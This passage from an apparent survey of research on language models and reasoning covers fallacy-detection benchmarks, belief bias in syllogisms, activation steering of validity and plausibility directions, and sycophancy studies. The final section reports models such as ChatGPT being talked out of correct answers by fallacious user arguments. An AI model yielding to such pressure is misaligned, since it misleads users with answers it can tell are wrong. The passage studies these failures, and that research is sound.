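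Scores also depend on how much explanation the test requires. In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) asked three older GPT models which of ten rules of fair discussion an argument broke, and counted an answer as correct only if both the rule and the reasoning were right. Accuracy ranged from 13 to 49 per cent when the prompt did not list the rules. GPT-4o, which had scored lowest, reached 86 per cent once the prompt included worked reasoning from a textbook. It could evidently apply the scheme but needed to be shown what the question required.

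Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForEx*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 107 sentences from news articles about the climate. Only about 20 per cent of the labels the models proposed matched the human ones. This figure understates how well the models did, because they could propose up to three labels for each sentence and most sentences had only one human label. GPT-5 proposed 290 labels, of which about 53 matched. That is roughly a third of the human labels, which numbered between 137 and 167 in total.

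More than 90 per cent of the models' labels came with an explanation that passed a check in the proof language Lean. But this check shows little about the quality of the explanations, because almost any label would pass with code like that in the researchers' example. That code assumes a rule that a broad conclusion from vague evidence is a faulty generalisation, assumes that the sentence is vague and broad, and then applies the rule to it.

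The 2026 competition was a harder test of detection because the organisers chose acceptable arguments that resembled fallacies. According to the official results from Touché (2026), the best system working from ordinary versions of the comments caught 78 per cent of the fallacies and passed 83 per cent of the acceptable arguments. A system apparently based on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 caught 65 per cent and passed 82 per cent. The organisers' language-model baseline caught 77 per cent but passed only 23 per cent, so it did no better than guessing.

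### Flagging good arguments

A detector can catch nearly every fallacy by calling nearly everything a fallacy. In the student workshop paper *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) examined this problem with 150 fallacious and 150 acceptable arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60 per cent of the acceptable arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", which often appear in fallacies too.

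A model trained on CoCoLoFa was 86.4 per cent accurate on that dataset's test comments but 60 per cent accurate on the new set, where it flagged 64 per cent of the acceptable arguments as fallacious. One wrongly flagged argument was that multiple studies had found exercise good for the heart, and that the writer should therefore go to the gym more often. Singh attributes this error to the word "studies" appearing with "therefore", and found similar errors with authoritative statements and causal language. Singh based this explanation on reading the errors. A firmer test would be to delete "therefore" from the same argument and see whether the model's verdict changed.

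To reduce the false alarms, Singh trained the model on 703 extra pairs of similar arguments, one acceptable and one fallacious. In one pair, the acceptable argument is that a plant died because it had no sunlight for two weeks, and the fallacious one is that it died shortly after someone played rock music, "so the music must have killed it". The share of acceptable arguments that the model flagged fell to 26.7 per cent, while the share of fallacies it caught rose from 84 to 95.3 per cent. The arguments in each pair still differ in wording, so the model may have partly learned to treat "shortly after" and "must" as signs of a fallacy. All these figures come from a single training run.

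Larger models also flagged too many arguments as fallacious when the question was short. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, asked only to answer yes or no to whether an argument had a logical fallacy, flagged every fallacy and 74 per cent of the acceptable arguments. A more detailed prompt that defined the two possible answers cut the false alarm rate to 18.7 per cent and still caught almost every fallacy. Singh suspects that the models are overcautious by default. The short question may also imply that there is a fallacy to find. Either way, a score from one prompt is weak evidence of what the model can distinguish.

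### When fallacies are rare

Half of the arguments in Singh's test are fallacious, which makes the detectors look more reliable than they would be on text with fewer fallacies. If π is the share of arguments that are fallacious, r the share of fallacies a detector catches and f the share of acceptable arguments it flags, then the share of its alarms that are right is

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 arguments are fallacious. Singh's improved model would catch 95.3 per cent of them, or about 48. It would also flag 26.7 per cent of the 950 acceptable arguments, or about 254. Only 48 of the 302 arguments it flagged, or 16 per cent, would be fallacious, compared with 78 per cent in the balanced test. The table gives the same calculation for other detectors in the study.

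| Detector | Fallacies caught, of 50 | Acceptable arguments flagged, of 950 | Alarms that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CoCoLoFa only | 42 | 608 | 6 |
| Trained on CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 48 | 254 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short question | 50 | 703 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, detailed prompt | 49 | 178 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed prompt | 49 | 88 | 36 |

Half of the improved model's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than about 5 per cent of acceptable arguments. Ordinary text would probably cause fewer false alarms than Singh's test, which deliberately includes many misleading phrases. Nobody knows how common fallacies are in ordinary text, and any estimate would depend on whose labels one trusted. *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) lists 18,925 items from US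 presidential debates for detection but only 3,388 for classification, which needs fallacious items. Fallacies therefore seem to be a minority even in those debates.

### Recognising a pattern or judging an argument

A model could do well on many of these tests just by recognising the kind of argument. Citing a talk-show host on climate change and citing a climatologist are both appeals to authority, but only the first is fallacious. If a dataset contains many bad appeals to authority and hardly any good ones, a detector can flag every appeal to authority and still score highly.

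Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that four fallacy datasets, including CoCoLoFa and MAFALDA, contain few proper uses of the argument patterns found in the fallacies. Annotators examined 183 supposedly acceptable items from these datasets, and only three properly used the same pattern as one of the tracked fallacies. The rest were arguments of other kinds, bare opinions, questions and fragments.

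The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write two new arguments on the topic of each fallacious comment. One, an acceptable twin, used the same pattern correctly, for example by citing a real expert. The other, a control, used a different pattern, such as generalising from a large set of temperature records. Both were written from scratch with similar length and tone, so leftover phrases from the original comment could not explain a false alarm.

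A detector trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6 per cent of the dataset's own acceptable comments but 58.9 per cent of the twins. It also flagged most of the controls, labelling 85.9 per cent of them with the pattern they actually used and only 0.4 per cent with the original fallacy. Singh and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to identify an argument's pattern but not to judge whether the argument used it correctly.

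The twins were mostly acceptable, since three student volunteers approved 67 of a sample of 72. The volunteers were reasonably good at spotting bad arguments, catching seven, seven and six of the eight fallacies that the researchers had hidden among the twins. The detector flagged 30 of the 53 approved twins based on CoCoLoFa. It is less certain that the controls were acceptable, because another panel approved only 77.5 per cent of a sample of them.

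A small sample of existing comments gave a similar result. The detector flagged seven of 13 acceptable comments that used a fallacy's pattern, compared with 21 of 110 acceptable arguments with other patterns.

General-purpose language models did better, but their results depended on which question they were asked. The researchers tested three of them in August 2026, without letting them write out any reasoning. In one version of the test, the models chose from a list of eight fallacies or answered "none". In the other, they only said whether the argument was fallacious. The last two columns give the difference in false alarms between the twins and the dataset's own comments, in percentage points.

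| Detector | Own comments flagged (%), list | Twins flagged (%), list | Difference, list | Difference, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6 | 58.9 | +42.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 | +0.5 | −25.6 |

With the list, all three models applied the name of the original fallacy to the twins much more often than to the controls. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models, too, respond to the pattern. But the list may encourage this, because "appeal to authority" describes a good citation of an expert as well as a bad one. When the models only had to answer yes or no, they flagged the twins less often than the ordinary comments, which they would not do if they only matched patterns. The reason may be that the twins were better arguments, or just that they were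 written in clear, machine-generated prose. Some of the ordinary comments may also deserve to be flagged, since experts often disagree about them.

Rewording is another control, as long as the new wording does not reveal the answer. The competition's organisers knew the correct labels when they rewrote the comments as "enhanced" versions. In the enhanced Honda comment, every Honda on the road is "a ticking time bomb" and two bad cars are all the proof anyone needs. The best score on the enhanced comments was 0.957, compared with 0.807 on the ordinary ones, and even simple programs that weighed how often words occurred reached about 0.88. Such programs cannot follow an argument, so a high score on the enhanced comments is no evidence that a model can judge one. A neutral rewrite, which only added missing context, barely changed how often the CoCoLoFa detector flagged acceptable comments. Bytyqi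 and Hautli-Janisz reworded each of their 43 textbook examples, but their accuracy figures combine the original and reworded sets, so they do not show whether rewording made the task harder.

Fallacy-detection methods give mixed results on new topics and sources. The trained detector in Singh's study lost 26 points of accuracy when applied to Reddit instead of news comments. The patterns that Papadopulos and colleagues extracted from LOGIC raised o4-mini's accuracy on Reddit comments from 82.8 to 84.7 per cent, but lowered it on presidential debates from 67.3 to 65.5 per cent. Showing the model similar examples from the debates raised its accuracy on them to 81.7 per cent. The researchers suspect that similar wording helped, because most of the debate test items had the same label, "emotional language".

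None of the usual labels fits the equal-transit-time explanation of lift well. Its conclusion follows from its premises, so it would not be a fallacy under Helwe and colleagues' definition. A test with the same controls could pair it with the sound argument about two walkers who leave one gate and reach the next village together. It could also apply the false premise to a new subject, for example by claiming that water parted by an island must meet again at the far end, so the water on the longer side flows faster. A model that evaluates the arguments should accept the one about the walkers, reject the other two and identify the assumption of equal times as the error in both.

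## Telling what follows from what is believable

Experts often disagree about whether an everyday argument contains a fallacy, but logic gives firmer answers about syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two classes of things using "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". For example, "No footballer is a swimmer; some swimmers are gardeners; so some gardeners are not footballers" is valid, and a reader can check this without knowing anything else about these groups.

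A model could still do well on syllogisms without checking them, if the valid ones in the test mostly had true conclusions and the invalid ones false conclusions. Researchers therefore cross validity with plausibility. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
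|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so someone who judges only by form will call both valid or both invalid. Someone who judges by whether the conclusion is believable will accept the arguments in the left column and reject those in the right. The content effect is the influence of a conclusion's plausibility on judgments of validity.

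It is reasonable to be suspicious of the argument about whales, because its conclusion is false and a sound argument can't have a false conclusion. But the fault is in the premise that all mammals walk, and the test is only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

### People and early models

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, found a large content effect in people. In their first experiment, people accepted 92 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 46 per cent of those with unbelievable conclusions. For invalid arguments, the figures were 92 and 8 per cent. People seem to have ignored logic when the conclusion was believable.

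Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, came to a different view after reanalysing 22 studies in which 993 people had also rated their confidence. Belief mainly affected how readily people answered "valid". It did not generally affect how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, although this varied with reasoning ability. Similarly, a strict and a lenient examiner may rank essays identically but pass different numbers of them.

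*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) compared people with five language models of the time, including GPT-3.5. All five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones. Syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

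The effect depended on the task. For simple comparisons, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", the researchers detected no effect on accuracy. In another task, the solver sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but many people pick 3. Both people and models did better when the rule was familiar, such as a minimum drinking age, although the advantage was not statistically clear in two of the models.

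### An experiment with 1,280 syllogisms

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) measured the effect in ten newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then looked for its cause in their activations.

There are 64 types of premise pair, which differ in their quantifiers and in the order of their terms. The researchers filled in each type with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a plausible conclusion (true in the real world, as in "some dogs are canines") and once with an implausible one (false, as in "some dogs are cats"). This made 1,280 syllogisms (64 × 10 × 2), of which about 42 per cent were valid.

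The researchers kept 30 per cent of the syllogisms for testing. One prompt asked for a single word, "valid" or "invalid". Another asked for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. If A is a model's accuracy on a group of syllogisms, the content effect is

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

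It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference to the model's answers and 1 if they depend only on plausibility. The table gives results for two models, with accuracy in per cent.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, one word | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, one word | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
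| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered in one word, it correctly judged 100.0% of plausible valid arguments and 60.9% of implausible ones, a gap of 39.1 points. For invalid arguments, it was right on 98.0% of the implausible ones and 67.5% of the plausible ones, a gap of 30.5 points. The two gaps average 34.8 points. With written reasoning, they shrank to 5.6 and 13.4 points. For Qwen3-14B with written reasoning, the average gap was close to zero, at 1.8 points by the printed accuracies and 1.7 by the paper's fuller results.

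Qwen2.5-32B accepted many invalid arguments with true conclusions and rejected many valid arguments with false ones. Qwen3-14B mostly made the second mistake, as did the smaller Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters recognised 29 per cent of the valid arguments with false conclusions.

Even without writing out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B was sensitive to logic. When the conclusion was plausible, it called 100 per cent of the valid arguments and 32.5 per cent of the invalid ones valid. When the conclusion was implausible, the figures were 60.9 and 2.0 per cent. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was 67.5 points for plausible conclusions and 59 for implausible ones. Trippas and colleagues warn against relying on such differences between percentages, but the pattern resembles the one they found in people. Plausibility affected how readily the model answered "valid"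 much more than how well it told valid arguments from invalid ones.

Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for one-word answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with written reasoning. Written reasoning did not reduce the effect for Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.063 without it and 0.064 with it. *Abstract Activation Spaces* gives a less favourable assessment of written reasoning.

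*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote steps that looked logical but ended with whatever was plausible, even though the prompt told them to ignore plausibility. The models could write at most 512 tokens. So written reasoning helps many models but doesn't reliably remove the effect of plausibility.

A content effect of zero is also no proof of good reasoning, because a model that answered "valid" every time would score zero too.

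### Recent models

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 99.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower when logic and belief conflicted than when they agreed, while that of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters was 46.9 points lower.

Most of Llama's difference probably has little to do with belief. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group were invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, a difference of 52 points. Llama came close to this, accepting only 16 per cent of the valid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula avoids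 the problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid with invalid. The problem doesn't affect the near-perfect scores of the best models either.

In 2026 the content effect was the subject of a competition, SemEval-2026 Task 11. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a description of one entry, explains that the dataset had 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations, and that the organisers scored entries by

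score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Under this formula, even a small content effect lowers the score sharply. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. Its accuracy was 96.34 per cent and its content effect was 2.15 on the competition's scale, so its score was only 44.86, or 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15).

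Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the same English task using a program that extracts each syllogism's form, partly with a language model, and looks it up in a table of 24 valid forms. A perfect score on syllogisms therefore doesn't require a general notion of validity.

The count of 24 valid forms depends on the assumption, made in traditional logic, that every class has members. Without it, as in modern logic, only 15 of them are valid. For example, "All labradors are canines; all labradors are dogs; so some dogs are canines" is valid only if labradors exist. Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested models on all 24 forms in English and Chinese. GPT-5 accepted the 15 and rejected the other nine every time. Bertolazzi and colleagues follow the traditional convention, so some of GPT-5's rejections would be mistakes by their labels.

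Gemini 3 Pro was less consistent. By the modern standard, it scored 99.0 per cent on one set of English syllogisms and 64.0 per cent on another, although the sets differed only in whether the class being discussed had any members. A model that judged only logical form would score the same on both. Zang and colleagues also describe small models as following traditional logic, but this is doubtful because their test contained no forms that are invalid under both conventions. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 100 per cent by the traditional standard in English, but it could have done so by accepting every syllogism.

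A model can also give a correct verdict with a bad explanation. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 had to decide whether sets of syllogistic statements could all be true together and, if they could, draw a diagram of the classes. When the statements used ordinary words, GPT-5 appears to have given the right verdict in 255 of 256 cases, but it explained only 239 of those correctly. When long random symbols replaced the words, every verdict was right, but about 10 per cent of the explanations were wrong.

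### Finding a direction for validity

Leading models now make few mistakes on syllogisms, but their accuracy doesn't show how they reach their answers. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined smaller open models, whose activations they could read and change.

They recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer. At each layer, they averaged the activations for all arguments the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

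v(validity) = mean(answered "valid") − mean(answered "invalid")

If each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 2) for valid arguments and (1, 4) for invalid ones, subtracting the second from the first would give (4, −2). Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. It gives a linear direction pointing from "invalid" towards "valid". The researchers built a plausibility direction in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged whether single statements, such as "all evergreens are pines", were true.

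The researchers tested each direction by steering the model with it. For validity, they added the direction to the model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". Steering power is the share of answers that this reverses. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering power for both validity and plausibility was close to zero in the early layers and close to 1 in some late ones, where a single direction could reverse nearly every answer.

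### How similar the two directions are

The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. It is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. For validity and plausibility, the average over the layers with high steering power was 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models, although the paper's text also gives the lower end as 0.48. A similarity of 0.6 means that moving one unit along the plausibility direction also moves the activations 0.6 units along the validity direction.

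Similarity to the validity direction was much lower for two controls. It was 0.10 to 0.13 for the direction from a task of choosing the broader of two terms, which used the same ten sets of terms, and −0.12 to −0.17 for a direction for whether a request was harmless. Shared vocabulary and a choice between two answers are therefore not enough to explain the overlap.

The controls don't rule out the possibility that part of the shared direction represents a general tendency to approve. The researchers took the activations just before the answer, and "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, while "hypernym" (a broader term) is not. A control that asked whether a sentence was grammatical would help test this.

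Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in some late layers also reversed many judgments of validity, and the validity direction reversed judgments of truth. Steering power across tasks exceeded 0.75 in at least one layer in nine of the ten models and reached about 0.5 in the tenth, Qwen3-4B.

Models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted this relationship to 57 combinations of model and prompt:

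CE ≈ −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity (+ 0.188 for one-word answers)

At a similarity of 0.6, this predicts a content effect of about 0.07 with written reasoning and 0.26 without it. The estimate of 0.557 is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.100 to 1.014.

The relationship may also be partly circular, because the researchers sorted the activations by the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. Judging from its accuracies, Qwen2.5-32B called 169 test arguments valid when answering in one word, and 67 per cent of those had plausible conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of the 215 it called invalid. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's would therefore mix some plausibility into the "validity" direction, and more of it in models with larger content effects. Sorting by the correct answers would have removed most of this imbalance.

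Circularity can't fully explain why the directions are similar. Written reasoning nearly removed the content effect in several models, which evens out the two groups, yet the directions remained about as similar as before. This is also a problem for the researchers' account, because if overlapping directions cause the content effect, it is unclear why the effect shrinks when the overlap doesn't. The researchers looked only at the last step of the written answer, so they suggest tracing how the two representations develop over the whole answer.

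### Steering against the content effect

To separate the two judgments, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the model's average activation on the validity task, whatever the answer, and subtracted its average activation on the plausibility task. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043.

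The paper gives Qwen3-14B's new accuracy as 96.70 per cent, up from 86.54. The new figure is identical to the model's accuracy with written reasoning, so it may be a copying error. The results are also a best case, because the researchers tried five multipliers on these two models and then picked the layer that worked best. The added vector may just make the model treat the question more as a logic problem, since the two tasks also differed in their instructions and only one included premises.

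Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, started from correct and incorrect answers. They subtracted the average activation behind a model's wrong answers from the average behind its right ones and used the difference for steering. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 syllogisms. Accuracy in the smallest Llama model rose from 58.2 to 73.6 per cent, and the content effect fell from 44.0 to 6.4. (These figures aren't comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues, because this measure also counts differences in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.)

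Without worked examples in the prompt, this method did not help two of the models, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. In that model, steering one way improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering the other way improved it on invalid ones. The vector apparently changed how readily the model answered "valid", much as plausibility does, and no single shift can both stop the model from rejecting valid arguments and stop it from accepting invalid ones.

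Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the direction of steering separately for each argument. They stored the model's activations for arguments whose validity they knew. For each new argument, a program found the most similar stored activations, took a majority vote of their validity labels, and steered the model towards that verdict. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent, but this can hardly be called an improvement in the model's own reasoning, because the vote supplied the verdict.

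### What would count as an internal notion of fallacy

Several researchers have described truth probes as reading a model's beliefs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts the objections of the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who pointed out that existing probes failed to generalise. They also argued that carrying information is not enough for belief, because a system must use the information to produce behaviour that fits it. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, for example, but a tree has no beliefs about the weather.

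Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to both objections. They built new datasets to test generalisation, and they changed activations to check that the directions they had found affected the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Their approach suggests a similar set of conditions for an internal notion of fallacy:

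- **Present:** the activations separate fallacious arguments from good ones.
- **Used:** the model's verdicts depend on this information.
- **General:** it also works for forms of argument that the researchers did not use to find it.
- **Distinct:** it follows the quality of the argument when truth or plausibility points the other way.

For syllogisms, there is good evidence that a model's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't reflect. Valentino and colleagues used the correct labels, and their program could often classify an argument correctly as valid or invalid from the activations when the model would have answered wrongly. Bertolazzi and colleagues' directions are weaker evidence because they come from the model's own answers. If a model wrongly called an argument valid, its activations went into the "valid" average. This method is sensible for studying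 what a model treats as valid, but it can't reveal a correct judgment behind a wrong answer.

Evidence that the model uses these directions is harder to interpret. Steering along them reversed nearly all answers, so they clearly affect the model's output. But steering worked only in late layers, just before the answer, where it may change the choice of word after the model has assessed the argument. Tracing how the model reaches its verdict would give better evidence. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues attempted this and found mechanisms for syllogisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with knowledge about the world.

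A model's activations can also contain information that its answers largely don't reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 medical cases, of which 144 were dangerous. The model flagged only 45 per cent of the dangerous cases, yet a probe on its activations scored a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time. The most successful steering method corrected 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

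The probe's score may overstate what the model recognised. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the physician's writing would score about 83 per cent. The same problem can affect a probe for fallacies if the good and bad arguments differ in style, as they do in many of the datasets of everyday arguments.

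The evidence that these results generalise is the weakest. Bertolazzi and colleagues included all 64 types of premise pair in both training and test data, so a direction could depend on recognising familiar forms, much like Fu and colleagues' table. Valentino and colleagues tried their steering vectors on ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 53.6 per cent in one model and from 53.6 to 56.4 in another, but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 in a third. On Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model notices when strict logic leads to a factually unacceptable conclusion, steering lowered accuracy in two models and left the third unchanged. A model steered to ignore content could be expected to do worse there.

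Behaviour gives stronger evidence than activations that models distinguish validity from plausibility. The best models judge validity almost perfectly even when the conclusion is absurd, which they couldn't do by relying on plausibility. In the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined, the activation directions for validity and plausibility overlap but are not the same. A stricter test would build a validity direction from correct labels, using only arguments with plausible conclusions, and then try it on arguments with implausible conclusions.

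Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, in which most valid arguments are also sound. Such text would contain few valid arguments with false premises, so it would do little to teach a model to separate validity from truth. They did not test this. Li, Yang and colleagues' success with placeholders fits the idea, because the model could learn only from the form of their training examples. A direct test would be to train small models from scratch on text with varying numbers of valid arguments for false conclusions.

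### Faults that logical form does not reveal

All this evidence concerns formal fallacies. A straw man or an equivocation has no fixed logical form, and a validity direction found with syllogisms may not respond to either.

The short version of the wing explanation goes straight from "the upper path is longer" to "so the air moves faster". Like the syllogism about roses, it is an invalid argument for a true conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B, answering in one word, misjudged about a third of such arguments. A model with a strong content effect might therefore accept the short version.

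A better sense of validity would help a model reject that version but not the full one, which is valid. To reject the full version, the model must judge the equal-time premise false, and it may fail to do so if its truth direction is based on agreement among texts.

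## Answering under a one-sided or fallacious prompt

A model asked a neutral question may say that the air above a wing reaches the trailing edge first, then agree with a user who argues that the two streams must arrive together. Researchers call this sycophancy if the model gave way to the user's view without evidence for it. They have recorded many such reversals, but few of their experiments show whether the fallacy changed the answer or whether any objection would have.

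### What a changed answer can show

Before attributing a model's wrong answer to a fallacy, a researcher has to rule out some simpler explanations. The model may get the question wrong even without the fallacious argument, so the researcher should first check that it answers correctly when the argument is absent. It may change its answer whenever a user disagrees, so it should also be tested with the claim that the streams arrive together and no argument for it. It may also accept every argument, so the researcher should compare its response to the fallacy with its response to a sound argument.

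The last check is awkward because a sound argument has a true conclusion, so nobody can write one for a wrong answer. One substitute is a valid argument with a false premise, which tests whether the model reacts to bad form or to false information. Another is to find questions that the model gets wrong and argue for the right answer. A model that judges arguments should change its answer more often when someone argues for the right answer than when someone argues against it.

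Small differences in wording can also distort the result. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined SycEval, a sycophancy test that compares objections made before and after a model answers. The SycEval paper reported that models yielded more to the early objections and attributed this to timing. But in the two mildest versions of the test, only the early objection named an answer, as in "I think the answer is B". Naming an answer made models follow the user more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, models yielded less to the early one in three of the five model and task combinations tested.

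The instruction about how to format the reply also affected how often models gave in. Moving it from the objection to the original question raised one small model's rate of giving in by 19 points and lowered another's by 7.8 on the same 36 questions, although the wording of the instruction also changed slightly. Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 replies to each prompt. A model that gives in a fifth of the time will usually seem never to give in if the researcher looks only at its most likely reply.

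### Two studies from 2023

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) describes a test called LOGICOM, in which one model, the persuader, debated another and tried to convince it of a claim such as "It should be illegal to declaw your cat". The test used 200 claims, two opposing ones on each of 100 topics, and each debate lasted up to ten rounds. In one version the persuader argued as well as it could. In another, a helper model rewrote its messages to include fallacies. In a third, the helper improved the messages without adding fallacies, to check whether having a helper was an advantage in itself.

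Fallacious arguments were 41 per cent more likely than logical ones to convince GPT-3.5, and 69 per cent more likely to convince GPT-4. These increases are relative, so if logical arguments convinced GPT-4 in 20 debates out of 100, fallacious ones would convince it in about 34.

LOGICOM compares fallacious arguments with better ones, which many later tests do not do. But its topics have no agreed right answer, so a model that changed its mind about declawing cats did not necessarily make a mistake. The helper's instructions also listed "false information" among the fallacies it could use, so some debaters may have believed an invented fact and reasoned from it correctly.

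*Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) tested ChatGPT on questions with definite answers that it had already answered correctly. A second copy of ChatGPT wrote a wrong solution to each question and then played a user who believed it. The two copies discussed the question for two rounds with the stated aim of finding the right answer. The first copy failed if it finally agreed on a wrong answer.

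The researchers ran each discussion twice, once with ChatGPT's solution first and once with the user's. ChatGPT failed in at least one of the two versions on 41.6 per cent of school mathematics problems and 79.2 per cent of formal deduction problems. On the mathematics problems, it failed 36.0 per cent of the time when its own solution came first and 12.3 per cent when the user's did. The effect reversed on the deduction problems, where it failed 37.8 per cent of the time when its own solution came first and 63.2 per cent when the user's did. The quality of the arguments can hardly explain such large differences, or the reversal.

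Uncertainty about the answer explains little of these failures to defend correct answers. ChatGPT failed to defend its answer on 35.1 per cent of the mathematics problems that it solved correctly in all nine extra attempts. The researchers also asked it before the discussion whether the user's solution was correct, and failures were only somewhat less common when it had said no. These results are good evidence that ChatGPT in 2023 was easy to talk out of a right answer, but the experiment did not test what happened when the user simply insisted.

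### LoFa's screening steps

*LoFa*, short for "logical fallacy", is a more careful test from Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?* It has 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments, or about ten for each question, which all support the same wrong answer with different fallacies. The test runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the test ends.
2. The user states the false claim without supporting it. If the model accepts the claim, the test ends.
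3. The user gives a fallacious argument for the claim and asks the question again. This happens up to three times, or until the model gives the wrong answer.

One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen. One argument for the false answer, silicon, is that the ground is covered in sand, which is mostly silicon dioxide. This is a hasty generalisation from sand to the whole crust. The argument would fail even for sand, since silicon dioxide is more than half oxygen by weight.

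The measure of resistance after k arguments is

LFR@k = (questions in V not answered wrongly after k arguments) / (questions in V)

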